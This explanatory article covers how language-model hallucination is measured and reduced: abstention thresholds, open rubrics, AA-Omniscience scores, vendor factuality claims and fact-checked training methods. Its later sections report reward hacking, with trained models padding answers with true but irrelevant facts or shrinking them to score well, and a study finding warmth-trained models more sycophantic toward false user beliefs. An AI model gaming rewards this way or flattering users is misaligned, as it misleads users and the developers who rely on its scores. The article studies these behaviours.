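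That card also reports a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in five areas, including questions about law and regulation and about finance and tax. The rate is presumably per claim, since about 6% of all responses contained an error. At 0.9% per claim, a legal answer with twenty claims would contain at least one mistake about one time in six if the errors were independent.

Comparisons between cards are even riskier. According to the news site Aigazine, the charts in the December card show GPT-5 Thinking making errors in 1.1% of claims and major errors in 7.3% of responses. The August chart had 4.5% and 4.8%. The error rate for claims fell by about three quarters while the rate for responses rose by about half, though the model is nominally the same. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of older models, but the opposite shifts suggest that the prompts or the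 grading changed too.

A model's error rate depends on the prompts. OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking on two public prompt sets. LongFact asks for detailed answers about particular objects or broad concepts, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. A judge model listed the claims in each answer, then used a browser to check them in batches of ten. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows that the model's error rate per claim was 1.0% or less on every set, under a quarter of its rate on ChatGPT conversations.

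The absolute error rates also depend on an imperfect judge model. When OpenAI had people independently check claims from the ChatGPT test, they agreed with the judge 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to catch more errors than the people did. That is somewhat reassuring, but a 25% disagreement rate is large next to a 4.5% error rate. The ratio between the error rates of two models scored by the same judge is probably more reliable than either rate alone.

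### How sure a model should be before it answers

The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, but the size of that penalty is arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues contrast making up an acronym's expansion with making up a lift's capacity limit, which could hurt someone. A more general score gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty.

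Suppose the model's best answer has a probability p of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

If it abstains, it gets 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile when p > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (1 + L) = t

A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering when its confidence is above the threshold t and abstaining when it is below. The next table gives t for four penalties, along with the points that the two models in the SimpleQA comparison would earn per 100 questions.

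| Error penalty L | Threshold t | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

With no penalty (L = 0), the score is just accuracy, and any guess is worth making. With L = 1, it is the net score. o4-mini loses its lead once L exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04, so it is the better choice only for someone who thinks 25 wrong answers do less harm than one right answer does good.

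At L = 1 both models score below 0, the score of a program that answers "I don't know" to every question. A model's total is positive only if the share of its attempts that are correct exceeds t, which is 50% at L = 1. That share is 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. SimpleQA is a hard test and the models were tested without web access, so these scores do not imply that either would do worse than abstaining on easier questions.

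The same incentive can be expressed as a reward, with 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so a model should answer only when p exceeds t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the first version again. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in their experiments because they found it simpler to understand. If leaving a question blank earns 75% credit, for example, one should answer only when more than 75% sure.

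The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. A model that gives 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time will answer many questions it should have left alone. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, does not measure hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the highest possible calibration error. Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert-level questions, reports calibration error beside accuracy, but that figure is not a hallucination rate.

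### Open rubrics

Students can adjust to exams that deduct marks for wrong answers because they know the marking scheme. Most AI benchmarks that penalise errors apply the penalty only when scoring, so the model can't adjust to it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric". For the net score, the added instructions would explain that a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For plain accuracy, they would tell the model to make its best guess.

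They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating the rule with a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding an instruction to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, similar to the rise for GPT-5-mini.

With L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero, even though the question stated the penalty. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to avoid a negative score, so a business cannot assume that asking a model for 90% certainty will produce it.

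Open rubrics also changed how well withholding inconsistent answers scored. In this method, a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers conflict. The method lowered the four models' ordinary accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, but with the rubric stated, it raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. With a penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

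That result is a little less impressive than it sounds. At zero penalty, the researchers replaced the abstention step with one that chose the better of the two answers, so the method no longer withheld anything and had no obvious reason to reduce accuracy. Its gains there were only one or two points. When they applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the method still improved all four scores. Caution seems to raise scores mostly because of the penalty itself, whether or not the models are told about it. The open rubric adds a fair test of whether a model can adjust its caution to the stakes.

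Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the important objection that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A passenger asking about a refund does not add that a wrong answer would be nine times as bad as a right one would be good. A model might do well under an open rubric and still guess freely when nobody mentions a penalty. Ordinary questions have ecological validity, meaning that they resemble the situation the test is supposed to predict. They could also test, as open rubrics cannot, whether the model works out for itself that a question about a lift's capacity calls for more care than one about an acronym.

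The objection is weaker for a business chatbot than for a consumer app, because the deployer writes the instructions that accompany every customer's question and can state the penalty there. The deployer should test with the same instructions, since results from other wording may not carry over. A scheme with only three outcomes also has no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 8 kg", a limitation that Kalai and colleagues accept.

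### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience goes part of the way towards an open rubric. Models are told to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, and are then scored with L = 1. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They chose these domains because together the six account for 44% of US wages, people working in them increasingly use language models, and the work depends on getting facts right.

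An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and people reviewed them. Each question had to have one short, exact answer. The agent rewrote ambiguous questions or dropped them. For example, it narrowed a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. It also discarded questions about the source document itself, such as when a page of the Python manual was last edited. Fewer than 2% of the questions depended on information first available in 2025, so a model with an older training cut-off was at little disadvantage.

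Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. Error rates on the benchmark are therefore much higher than a deployer should expect on routine customer questions, and they are useful for comparing models rather than for forecasting complaints. The models must also answer from memory, without documents or tools, so a chatbot that answers from company documents needs a separate test of faithfulness to those documents.

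A judge model sorts each response into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did. Changing the judge can shift the results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its broader Intelligence Index in August, scores rose slightly, although the rankings stayed largely the same.

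Partially correct answers get no credit in accuracy or net score, but they count in the denominator of the hallucination rate. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate without abstaining by giving vague but true answers.

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues originally named the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Its main oddity, they point out, is that a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in November 2025. No real model came close to abstaining that much. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and the next 65%. Scores have since risen so far that a 0 would no longer be competitive.

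Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. If models had memorised the public questions, they would do better on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models in October 2026, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower, which is good evidence against widespread memorisation. A business can therefore run the public questions on its own configuration of a model and expect a result close to the one on the full test.

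In the same month, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which removed "saturated" questions, those that had become too easy to tell models apart. Most models' net scores fell as a result, although the models had not changed. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20, has an accuracy of 60%, a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 50%. Removing 30 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy to 43% and its net score to 14. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate is calculated only from questions the model didn't answer correctly. Hallucination rates should therefore have moved less than the other two measures, but accuracy figures and net scores from before October 2026 are not comparable with current ones.

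## How factual reliability differs from general capability

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests in areas such as coding, science and office work. Their net scores on AA-Omniscience were also close, at 42 and 43. But their accuracy figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) differed. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and about 20% wrongly, while Argon answered 50% correctly and about 8% wrongly. A business that compared only the headline scores would miss that Astra gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

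Astra answered more questions correctly than Argon, but its hallucination rate was also higher, at 51% compared with 15%. Accuracy is the usual measure of a model's knowledge, while the hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't give a correct answer. Neither measure fully separates knowledge from caution. A cautious model may withhold answers that it would have got right, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA, so Argon may have been able to answer somewhat more questions than its accuracy suggests.

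### "Choose the most capable model, because it knows most"

The argument is that the most capable model has the most knowledge, and that the model with the most knowledge will give customers the fewest false statements.

Among the very top models, Index scores roughly match accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads on both, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second on both. Elsewhere the link is loose. Argon scored 23 points higher on the Index than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its accuracy was 5 points lower. The Index also gives little weight to accuracy or restraint. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the current Index and restraint 5%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate fell from 59% to 4%, its Index score would rise by less than three points.

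The best-scoring model also varies by subject. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and science. Those models are now old, but an insurer still has no reason to assume that the overall leader also leads on insurance.

A model can have the highest accuracy and still give more wrong answers than a rival. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 at its extra-high effort setting had the highest accuracy on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, 57%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was only 20, so it must have answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which counts wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, was therefore 86%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of about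 55% and a net score of 33, which implies about 22% wrong. A buyer who chose GPT-5.5 over Gemini for its accuracy would have got about two more right answers per 100 questions, but also about 15 more wrong ones.

Models also don't reliably get better, from one release to the next, at declining questions they can't answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released after GPT-5.5, had a hallucination rate of 92%. Artificial Analysis (2026) then found that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% and was four points more accurate, so the improvement did not come only from declining more questions. Wrong answers fell from about 38 per 100 questions to about 20. But on the newer version of the benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59%, against 50% for GPT-6 Astra, although its Index score is five points higher.

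Still, enough knowledge can make up for a model's tendency to guess when unsure, because it leaves fewer questions to guess at, as with Fable 5.2.

### Current scores

The next table shows leading models' results per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience 1.1, a set of 3,000 private questions. Each model gets each question once and has no tools. The figures for the two Google models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' December leaderboard.

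| Model (reasoning effort) | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65–77 | 14–21 | 9–14 | 59% | 44–63 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4 | 38 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

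The numbers of wrong answers, Opus 5.5's accuracy and Fable 5.2's hallucination rate are calculated from the published scores, and rounding can shift them by a point. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate and places its accuracy below only Fable 5.2's. Astra's accuracy is therefore between Opus 5.5's 65% and the 77% of the lowest of Fable 5.2's three leading settings. The other ranges in Astra's row follow from this one.

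On these questions, Fable 5.2 gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is a better choice than both at any error penalty. Compared with Carbon, Fable 5.2 gives 21 more right answers per 100 but also 8 more wrong ones, so it scores higher as long as a wrong answer does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. Above that penalty, Carbon scores higher, until Argon overtakes it at a penalty of 4 or 5.

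Small differences in the table mean little. If the questions are a random sample of the ones that matter, chance could move an accuracy figure by nearly two points either way. It could move Fable 5.2's hallucination rate by about four points either way, since that rate depends only on the 630 or so questions the model did not get right. Chance could therefore explain the difference between 57% and 59%, but not the difference between either figure and 11%.

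Scores from version 1 do not belong in the table. Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% on version 1 in September to 4% on version 1.1 in October, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the easiest questions, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or erroneous. Some of Argon's apparent mistakes on version 1 may have been errors in the answer key, but that is only a guess, and it does not explain why Astra's rate stayed about the same.

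News reports can add to the confusion by misstating what a hallucination rate measures. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reported that Carbon hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions. The number matches Carbon's hallucination rate at medium effort, which Artificial Analysis rounds to 4%, but that rate counts only responses that were not correct. Voss also reported that Carbon answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, so wrong answers can make up at most 4.2% of the other 55%, or about 2.3% of all questions. The article therefore overstated how often Carbon hallucinates at medium effort. Its figure also doesn't apply at high effort, where Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%.

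A low rate also doesn't help a business that cannot get the model. In late October, Artificial Analysis noted that Google was offering Carbon only to selected users. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) places one point above Carbon on the Index. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neon has replaced Argon in the Gemini app. Someone who tried the app in early November and again in December therefore used two different models, and Argon's 4% is not evidence about Neon.

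### "Choose the model with the lowest hallucination rate"

This rule fails most obviously for very small models. In September 2026, when Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard was still on version 1, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on it, at 1%. That model has about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. Elon Musk has said Grok 4 has three trillion.

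A 1% rate means that MiniCPM5-1B gave at most one wrong answer per 100 questions, but it doesn't show how many it got right. No model outside the top three had a net score above 43, which limits MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy to about 44%, and the true figure is probably far lower for a model of its size. If it got 5 questions in 100 right and one wrong, it would have declined or only partly answered the other 94. An airline that gave customers such a chatbot, without any documents to answer from, would have paid for a system that mostly referred them to its phone line.

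A model with a lower hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers, because the rate covers only the questions the model did not get right. On version 1.1, LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8%, slightly better than Carbon's 11% at high effort. But Carbon's rate applies to the 42% of questions it did not get right, while LFM3's probably applies to nearly all of them. LFM3 therefore gives more wrong answers than Carbon, as well as fewer right ones, unless it answers about 42% of the questions correctly, which would be very surprising for such a small model.

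A business chatbot with good company documents or web search results needs to remember much less, but restraint is still not the only thing that matters when choosing a model. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to know enough to search for the right thing. They give the example of a software question about "MCP", which clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other programs. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. And a model that declines to answer an obscure question about case law will not necessarily decline when a policy folder doesn't contain the answer.

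The hallucination rate is most useful for choosing between models with similar accuracy. In the spring 2026 comparison, a buyer using it would have chosen Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview over GPT-5.5 and given up two right answers per 100.

### Size and reasoning effort

A model's size seems to affect how much it knows much more than whether it holds back when it doesn't know. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tended to have higher accuracy, with Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 ahead of smaller ones. Net scores did not follow the same order. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat some larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate of 51% was low at the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's range, had the lowest rate, which the announcement gives as 28% in one place and 26% in another. The larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus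 both had rates of 48%.

The comparison shows that a model can decline questions without being large or having broad knowledge. This fits evidence from inside the models that they can have a signal for an unfamiliar name without having any facts about it. The comparison cannot show that small size makes a model more careful, because these models also differ in their training.

Reasoning effort has little effect on recall, at least near the top of the range. Between high and maximum effort, Fable 5.2's accuracy rises from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67. GPT-6 Astra's net score on version 1 was 44 at high effort and 43 at both higher settings. This makes sense if the questions mostly ask for stored facts, since more time helps a model work out a sum but can't recover a date it never learned.

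Reasoning effort can still affect how readily a model declines to answer. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Perhaps longer reasoning more often produces a plausible answer, which the model then gives instead of declining. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how many are right, which the hallucination rate alone does not measure.

This matters to a deployer because the headline scores usually come from settings that are too slow for a live chat. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's Index score and the wait before its answer begins at each setting:

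| GPT-6 Astra's effort setting | Intelligence Index | Seconds before the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3 |
| Medium (the default) | 52 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 37 |
| Extra-high | 55 | 97 |
| Maximum | 57 | 200 |

The default setting is medium effort, whereas the 50% hallucination rate was measured at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a wait of nearly four minutes and a cost of $26.54 per Index task at maximum effort. An ordinary customer question would cost far less, because the Index includes long office and programming tasks, but few passengers would wait four minutes to learn a baggage limit. Since the model's net score is only three points lower at high effort, the maximum setting seems hard to justify for simple factual questions.

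### Training for warmth

Developers also train models for qualities unrelated to facts, such as a friendly manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) examined the effect of this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. They trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. They then compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

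Averaged over models and tasks, the warm versions were wrong about 7 percentage points more often than the originals, and about 12 points more often when the user's message also expressed sadness. They were also more likely to agree with a false belief the user had stated. General capability hardly changed, since the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company that checked a friendlier model only against such tests would have missed the increase in errors.

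The decline seems to come from warmth itself rather than from any slight damage caused by additional training. Ibrahim and colleagues trained some of the models to be cold instead, on the same conversations, and these did not show the same decline. Warmth may have this effect because human writers also soften unwelcome facts when they are trying to be kind.

The researchers trained for warmth alone, so the experiment does not show that every friendly chatbot is unreliable. A commercial developer can train for warmth and accuracy together and test for both. The error count does not distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lack of restraint, but the preserved test scores suggest that the warm models still had most of their knowledge and used it less well. For an airline, the practical lesson is to retest the chatbot after any change of tone and to include messages from upset customers, who are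 the most likely to ask about refunds.

### Releases tuned for facts

Developers can also make models more factual, and in 2026 OpenAI advertised several releases as improvements in factuality over the models they replaced. In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that the company found 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims in the new model's answers to medical, legal, financial and other high-stakes questions than in those of GPT-5.3 Instant. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reduction was 37.3%.

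In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for everyone else. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna. OpenAI attributed Sol's improvement to better use of the sources it finds, so a business that runs the model without search may not see the same gain.

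The accompanying technical report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), shows how much the results depend on the choice of test prompts. OpenAI used three sets: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations users had flagged for errors, and the high-stakes prompts. Sol's error rates fell by roughly 60% on all three. Luna's fell by more than 60% on the high-stakes prompts but by only about 30% on the other two, and the announcement mentioned only the high-stakes figure. Customers of a shop or an airline ask factual questions that are rarely medical or legal, so 30% is probably the better estimate of Luna's improvement for those businesses.

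Even an accurate percentage reduction doesn't show how common errors were before. If half of the old model's responses contained an error, a 68% reduction would lower that to 16%, or 34 fewer flawed responses in every 100. If the old rate was 5%, the same reduction would mean about three fewer. OpenAI chose its prompts to bring out hallucinations and warns that the resulting rates do not reflect how often errors occur in normal use. The set of flagged conversations also favours any new model, as thezvi noted of an earlier release.

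Shorter answers could explain part of the improvement. OpenAI designed the August models to give more focused replies, and on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, Sol's replies were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If its replies to the high-stakes prompts were also 21% shorter, and the number of flawed responses fell in proportion, the shorter length would explain less than a third of the 68% reduction. The rest presumably comes from Sol giving better answers or declining to answer more often. OpenAI's two measures can't separate these, because they count errors per claim and per response but not declined questions.

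The May figure counts claims and the August figure counts responses, so they can't be combined to show that Sol makes 85% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant. Each figure is decent evidence that the newer model in each comparison makes fewer factual errors than the older one on difficult questions, since both faced the same prompts, but neither figure shows how the newer model compares with a competitor's.

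Absolute rates are easier to interpret but also easier to misuse. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, cut factual error rates from 53.6% to 16.7% at low reasoning effort on the company's own benchmarks, a 69% reduction that almost matches Sol's. Blake doesn't identify the prompts or the model that scored 53.6%, and treats 16.7% as the minimum error rate businesses should expect in practice. This doesn't follow, because an error rate above 50% suggests that OpenAI again used deliberately hard prompts, and ordinary customer questions should then produce fewer errors.

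A buyer also needs to know whether the tuned model is the one on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant to both developers and ChatGPT users, but the August version of Sol is available only in ChatGPT's ordinary chat. ChatGPT's Work mode and OpenAI's programming tool Codex kept the July version, so two different models were called GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis presumably tested the version available to developers when it recorded a 92% hallucination rate for "GPT-5.6 Sol". That result does not contradict the 68% reduction OpenAI reported, because OpenAI compared the other version with an older model, using different questions. But a company that read about the improvement and built its chatbot on GPT-5.6 Sol would not have received the improved version.

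## Training models on fact-checked claims

Developers can make a model's claims more accurate by training it on its own answers, if they can tell which answers are more accurate. People are too slow to check enough answers for this. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one machine-written biography. The researchers used software instead, and much of the later research builds on their method.

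### Ranking a model's own answers

The recipe has five steps:

1. The model answers each question several times. Tian and colleagues collected ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people, and six answers to each of six questions about 200 medical conditions.
2. A second model splits every answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. Software gives each claim a score for how likely it is to be true.
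4. The average of these scores becomes the score of the answer. In every pair of answers to the same question, the one with the higher score is the preferred answer. Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs.
5. Training makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

Tian and colleagues tried two ways of scoring claims. In the first, a small fact-checking model checks whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports the claim. The second needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the model answers it 20 times. If the most common answer comes up 15 times, the claim scores 75%. However, a mistake the model makes consistently also gets a high score.

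For the last step they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β log (π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

- x is the question, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability of answer y under the model in training. π_ref(y | x) is its probability under a frozen copy from before this training.
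- β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all the pairs.

The two models are identical at the start, so both ratios are 1, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The formula has no term for truth, so the result depends on how well the software ranked the answers.

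The next table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. The test questions were about people and conditions that did not appear in training.

| Version | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Before factuality tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
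| Tuned with Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Tuned with the model's own confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Tuning with Wikipedia checks led the model to make fewer false claims and more true ones. Human checkers confirmed the improvement on the older Llama 1, rating 85% of the claims in its biographies correct after tuning, up from 58%. The gains were smaller when Tian and colleagues tuned Meta's finished chat version, a more relevant test for businesses, which normally start from a finished chatbot. Wrong claims per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1, and wrong claims per medical answer only from 5.5 to 5.3.

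Preferred answers usually still contain some false sentences, and training on rankings of whole answers makes those more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels each sentence and excludes from training the false ones in preferred answers and the true ones in rejected answers. On the paper's own test set, this raised the share of correct sentences from Llama 3.1 8B from 49% to 78%, compared with 68% for ordinary DPO. However, the model that labelled the training data also graded this test. A separate grader, which counted claims, gave a rise only from 19% to 26%. I put more weight on the second result.

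### Rewards for reasoning models

DPO trains a model on answers collected before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers as it trains, and software scores each one. Developers had used this method to improve reasoning models at mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but it did not make them more factual. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that web search results supported 45% of the claims in DeepSeek-R1's long answers, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without extended reasoning.

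The researchers based a reward on the share of an answer's claims that were supported. VeriScore, the program that extracts claims and checks them against search results, took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training, so they rebuilt it to take under five seconds. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, first on 3,000 examples and then with rewards on about 4,000 questions. For each question, the model wrote four answers, and training reinforced those that scored above their average.

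Online training raised the share of supported claims, averaged over six benchmarks, from 45.0% to 68.1%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reached almost the same figure, 67.8%, but a judge model rated its answers higher than the original model's only 38% of the time, compared with 54% for online training.

### Why answers shrink

If a model is rewarded only for the share of its claims that are true, it can improve its score by saying less, as it can with claim-level error rates. An answer with 5 true claims out of 5 scores 100%, while one with 18 out of 20 scores 90%, even though it contains more than three times as many true claims.

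Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to prevent this with a reward that has three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. The second part rewards detail and the third rewards relevance and general quality, with weights λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Here is how the first two parts change the comparison:

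| Reward | 5 true of 5 | 18 true of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| F/T | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| F/(T + 1) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| F/(T + 1) + 0.1 log(1 + F) | 1.01 | 1.15 |

The extra 1 in the denominator, added to avoid dividing by zero, is already enough to put the longer answer ahead. But the correction is mild, and with 17 true claims out of 20, the longer answer would score 0.81 and lose again.

The researchers trained a separate model with each of several weightings:

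| Detail weight λ | Relevance weight μ | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The models in the second and third rows do very well in every column except the last. They had learned to pad their answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model from an early run said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A detail term on its own encourages this padding, and the relevance term largely stops it. The paper sets the detail weight to zero for its main model.

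Adding reward terms for detail and relevance does not always keep answers from getting shorter. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave a model one point if every factual sentence in its answer had support and zero otherwise. On an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 51%, but the average answer shrank from 19.4 claims to 8.6. Adding the two terms, each with a weight of 0.1, raised the average only to 8.9 claims. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the same terms restored the length.

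The detail term can be too weak to offset the higher risk of failure in longer answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. The longer answer loses about 0.42 points on average, while the detail term adds at most 0.13.

Wang and colleagues did better by specifying what each answer should contain. Two commercial models wrote a checklist of key points for every question, and the reward combined factual support (50%), coverage of the checklist (40%) and relevance (10%). After training, the DeepSeek model gave fully supported answers 38% of the time, with 17.8 claims per answer, and covered more of the checklist than before. When the reward measured only coverage, fully supported answers fell to 15%.

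Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, also used an all-or-nothing reward, but gave the reward unless retrieved web pages contradicted the answer. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while DPO lowered it to 53.4%. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the shorter answers were better. The result depended on a penalty for drifting from the original model. When this penalty was too weak, the model again learned to write brief, uninformative answers. The method also gives an invented claim full reward if the retrieved pages don't mention the subject.

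### How well the results hold up

The least favourable evidence comes from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* by Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), who tried to reproduce five published methods, including Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, and could not fully reproduce any of them. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the results on the same four tests. Apart from one small gain and one artefact, no method did significantly better than the model without factuality training.

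The artefact is another example of the short-answer problem. A method called FAITH produced biographies with the highest share of supported claims, 37% against 35% for the untrained model. But its biographies contained an average of 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model.

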